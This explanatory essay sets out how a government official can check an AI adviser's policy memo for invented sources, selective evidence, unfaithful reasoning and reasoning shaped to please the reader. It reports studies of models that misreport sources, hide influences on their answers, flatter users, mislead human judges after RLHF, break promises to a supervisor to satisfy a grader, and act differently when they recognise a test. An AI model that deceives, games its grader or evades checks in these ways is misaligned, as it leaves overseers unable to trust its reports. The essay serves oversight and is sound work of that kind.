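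Citations are the easiest part of an AI's advice to check. Software can confirm that an article exists, and an official can ask the model to quote the passage that supports each claim. Fok and Weld found that a passage from a trusted source is one of the few explanations that let people verify an answer. But a passage shows only that the source makes the claim, not whether other studies disagree.

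An official can also redo calculations and run code if the model provides its inputs along with its result, as EPA eventually did with the kiln tests. With a working spreadsheet, an official could change one assumption about how cancer risk rises with dose and see whether the recommended limit changes. Tests can show that a program gives the right results, but only for the cases someone thought to test.

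People can check a model's forecasts once the outcomes are known. Suppose the model had said in 1981 that belt use had a 60% chance of rising by at least five points. That one outcome would not show whether 60% was a good estimate, but the Brier score for 200 such forecasts on many subjects would show whether the model was usually close. The agency would have to write the forecasts down in advance and count the ones that turned out badly wrong. Even then, a good record on next month's prices may not carry over to a rule's effects in ten years, and developers will probably have replaced the model by the time the long-term results arrive. Nobody can score a forecast about an option that the agency rejected.

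The model's value judgments remain, such as how much inconvenience to drivers is worth one life saved. An official can ask the model to list these separately from its factual claims and to give the recommendation that would follow from each alternative judgment. Nobody can check whether a value judgment is correct, but the official can make it personally instead of unknowingly accepting the model's choice.

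## How can an AI adviser's reasons be faked, and which checks catch it?

An official can confirm that a memo's sources exist and redo its arithmetic, and the memo can still mislead. Suppose a model had recommended in 1981 that NHTSA repeal the passive-restraint rule. Its reasons could have been faulty in any of these ways:

- The memo cites a survey of drivers that nobody carried out.
- Every survey it cites is real, but it leaves out the ones in which belt use more than doubled.
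- It says the rule costs too much, but the model recommended repeal because its supplier had instructed it to favor fewer regulations.
- The model's developer had rewarded it in training for arguments that people accepted, so it writes arguments that officials tend to accept, whether or not they are sound.

A check that catches one of these faults can miss all the others.

### Invented support

The plaintiffs in Hennepin County v. HHS could look up all seven of the agency's citations, but an official with a long memo may have time to check only some. Suppose a memo makes 40 claims, each with a source, and two of the sources are invented. If the official checks 10 claims at random, the chance of missing both invented sources is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or 0.56, so the chance of catching at least one is 0.44.

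Whether this deters anyone depends on the penalty. Someone benefits when the official accepts the advice, perhaps the company that sells the model or a staff member who wants the policy. Let *G* be that party's gain if the invention goes unnoticed, *L* the loss if the official catches it, and *p* the chance of catching it. Inventing a source has a positive expected gain if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so the penalty deters only if *L* is greater than *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

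| Claims checked | Chance of catching at least one of two inventions | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Chance of catching a single invention | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

These figures assume that the gain disappears once the official finds an invented claim. If the official only deletes the claim and still follows the advice, then with 10 checks the penalty for two invented claims has to exceed 2.26 times the gain.

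Software can confirm that all 40 sources exist, so sampling is more useful for the slower task of checking whether a source supports the claim that cites it. If each source takes 15 minutes to read, a sample of 10 takes two and a half hours, while all 40 take ten hours. The official should choose the sample after the memo is finished, because an adviser who knows which claims the official will check can put the weak ones outside the sample.

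### True but selective support

A memo that makes 40 true claims but omits the main contrary study passes all of these checks, even if the official verifies every claim. To catch the omission, someone has to search for relevant evidence that the memo left out.

An official can often tell that a memo is lopsided from the studies it omits, without knowing which studies are right. Suppose an independent search finds 20 studies of automatic belts, ten that favor repeal and ten that favor the rule. The memo cites 12 of them, including all ten that favor repeal. If the model had chosen its 12 without regard to their results, the chance that all eight missing studies would favor the rule would be about 1 in 2,800. There may be an innocent explanation, such as poor methods in the missing studies, but the official now knows to ask for it.

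The search for contrary evidence has to be independent of the adviser. If two searchers each have a 0.7 chance of finding the main contrary study, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one finds it is 0.91. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same study, in which case the second search adds little.

A model can also find the contrary study and misreport it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models report sources that clash with their training. In 65.1% of cases, and in 96.7% of those on safety and social topics, a Claude Sonnet model rejected the source as misinformation in its reasoning and then misreported it. GPT-4o's most common failure was harder to notice because its reasoning covered the document's structure, with no mention of departing from the document. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with faithful reasoning in 81.3% of cases.

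Someone who read only Claude's reasoning would see what looks like a responsible concern about accuracy. To see the fault, a reader must also know that the task was to report what the source said. An official who asks for a summary of the evidence should therefore keep the instructions with the memo and compare some summaries with the originals, starting with the studies that count against the recommendation.

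### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A model can cite all the relevant studies and still give reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. Researchers call a model's stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions for faithfulness: the written steps must influence the answer, the answer must depend on them, and the account must be complete and sound. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them look open to inspection whether or not that reasoning meets these conditions.

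In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI models' reasoning mentions the hints that change their answers. They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favored a certain answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint (method described in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so a long explanation was no sign of openness. In another part of the study, training led models to rely on hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

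Young then ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Some of this variation may come from the method of measurement, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

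A rougher count by keywords is more worrying for anyone who reads only the finished memo. The models mentioned the hint in their working in about 87.5% of cases, but in their answers to the user in only about 28.6%. An official who could also see the working would learn of many influences that the memo left out.

Hints in exam questions are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to logically opposite questions and supports each with a different argument. An official can check for this by asking in one session whether to repeal the rule and in another whether to keep it. If the answer is yes both times, at least one of the two arguments is not the real reason for the answer.

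According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier studies found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. But another study found that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. A long calculation therefore probably shows how the model reached its result better than an argument for repeal does, since a model could settle on "repeal" before writing any reasons.

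A more direct check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the answer changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this check. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program with a function that picks a random number. The function takes two inputs named "max" and "min", and when max is 10 and min is 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which does not affect what the program does, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had misled it.

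In another case, a model had helped an employee get around safety review and legal oversight, and the experiments traced this to a line in its standing instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". This case is closer to an official's situation, because an official may never see the instructions that a supplier or another office has given the model, and a memo may not mention them.

A complete investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict which changes would alter the answer.

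To check a memo, an official could ask the model for its recommendation 30 times with the true cost of $1 billion and 30 times with a cost of $100 million. If the model recommended repeal 27 times in each set, cost did not decide the matter, even if the memo gives it as the reason. If removing one line of the instructions then cut that number to 5, the official would have found a cause the memo left out. This method can find only causes that someone thinks to test. Karvonen and colleagues caution that many of the explanations they generated are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they rely on the measured changes instead.

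### When a good argument is enough

Like Seidenfeld, Murray (2020) argues in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* that a reasonable justification can stand even if it hides the true reason, and that the Supreme Court was therefore wrong to reject the census question for pretext. Murray would treat a false reason only as evidence that the agency relied on something the law forbids, such as race, as courts do with false excuses in job discrimination cases.

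The less of an AI adviser's argument an official can check, the more the adviser's real reasons matter. If the official has confirmed the inputs to a cost calculation and redone the sums, nobody needs to know why the model produced it, just as with a machine-checked proof. But the case for repealing the passive-restraint rule rested partly on a forecast of what drivers would do. An official who can't check a forecast has to rely on how the model arrived at it.

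A model's skill at arguing also affects how strongly a convincing argument supports its recommendation. Suppose repeal is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the model can write a convincing case for a right recommendation 90% of the time. If it can do the same for a wrong one 80% of the time, a convincing case raises the chance that repeal is right only from 50% to 53%. If it can do so for a wrong one only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. Checking exposes bad arguments that would otherwise convince, so an argument's origin matters less when the official can check more of it.

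Murray's use of pretext as a clue also applies well to AI advisers. If the stated reason did not affect the recommendation, the official should look for an improper influence, such as the supplier's commercial interests. If the official finds none and can check the whole argument, they can still rely on it.

The law's reluctance to look behind stated reasons does not apply to AI advisers. The Supreme Court discourages judges from probing officials' motives because this intrudes on another branch of government, a concern that does not arise when someone runs a model 60 times. The test also gives better evidence than anything Judge Furman had, since he could not rerun the events of 2017 without Ross's wishes to see what would have happened.

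Murray also warns that a ban on pretext encourages agencies to give more deceptive explanations. Developers could create the same incentive by penalizing a model whenever its written reasoning mentions an improper influence. The model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the influence or by following it without mentioning it.

### Reasons shaped to please the reviewer

The simplest way for an AI adviser to please a reader is to agree. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks whether it was wrong not to tip when picking up food. The model answered no in 14 of 15 attempts, but when the question included the opinion that the person was in the wrong, it answered yes in 4 of 5. An official can guard against this by asking for advice before revealing a preference, and by asking again in a new session while claiming the opposite preference.

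Training can also make a model better at winning approval for wrong answers. Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to score well with the second. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

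Training raised the rate at which people approved the models' work by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved the work's accuracy. In two versions of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2%. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though people spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs. Some of the trained models' answers cited made-up statistics, and others quoted real passages selectively.

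The programming results also show the danger of predictable checks. People usually tested a program with a few simple inputs, and Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The trained model then wrote incorrect programs that passed every test people tried. Some of these programs failed most of the tests in a fuller set.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. In the reading task, the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers never saw the passages. The researchers reran one of the three settings with a newer model and full passages for both models, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy fell back to near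 chance. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it fairly represents the position of an official who can't see the source material. A scorer without the passage can reward only how convincing an argument sounds. Results improved after the scorer and the model both received the full text, which is a reason to insist on source documents, although Chandna and colleagues changed other things at the same time.

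Models can also learn to put the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work in training, ahead of the people they are supposed to help. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had not gone through safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding job only by breaking the promise.

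A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version broke its promise almost 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the main effect was that it did so less often after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which models could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

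OpenAI did not release these versions, and the invented documents may have had side effects. Even so, the results make a model's good behavior in tests harder to interpret, since it may last only while the model believes someone is rewarding it. Some models in the study also recognized the experiment as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. A check is more informative if the model can't tell it from ordinary work.

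Developers could also deliberately train a model to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Which legal rules carry over

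The *Chenery* principle, which holds an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, can easily be applied to an AI adviser. The official saves the memo with the question, the instructions, the sources and the model version, and treats any later explanation as new advice. With this record, the official can also rerun the request with one thing changed. The file should contain every draft, because an official who asks five times and keeps the most agreeable memo is looking for a rationale, as Ross's staff did.

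A duty to disclose data is easier to impose on an AI adviser than on an agency. Judges need a legal basis to demand an agency's data, but an official can refuse advice that comes without its sources and calculations. Disclosure lets a checker find invented sources and wrong sums, and gives anyone looking for omissions a list of what the adviser used. But much of a model's knowledge comes from training text, and nobody can trace a particular claim back to that text. The official should treat a claim without a source as cheap talk, however confident it sounds.

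The duty to answer objections is a weaker check on an AI adviser than on an agency. A model can answer 50 objections in a minute, so only the content of its answers counts. Its concessions are also hard to interpret, since it may have recognized a good point or may just be agreeing with the official. The official can test for this by including an objection they know is wrong. If the model concedes that one too, its other concessions are weak evidence that those objections were right.

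An opponent with access to the source documents is the best protection against selective support, because an opponent has a reason to look for the missing study. Experiments on debate between AI systems suggest that a second model can sometimes fill this role. It should come from a different developer, to reduce the chance that both models miss the same things, and it needs the source documents as well as the memo. People who would lose from the policy are likely to search harder than a model, and the agency could let them by publishing the memo with its proposed rule. But officials might stop asking frank questions if they expected their opponents to read the answers.

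The hardest rule to transfer to AI advisers is a penalty for being caught. A model loses nothing when an official rejects its advice, so the penalty has to fall on a person or a company. An official could reject a whole memo over one invented source, and a contract could make the supplier pay. If a supplier earns $10,000 from a memo with two invented claims and the official checks 10 of its 40 claims at random, the penalty must exceed about $12,600, on top of the lost $10,000, to make the inventions unprofitable.

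Developers can also penalize a model by feeding its mistakes back into training. This may teach it to be accurate, but Højmark and colleagues' results suggest it may also learn what the grader rewards and behave differently when it expects something else to be rewarded. Developers could keep some checks out of training and change them often. If the model were much less accurate on those than on the checks used in training, they would know it had mostly learned to pass the familiar ones.
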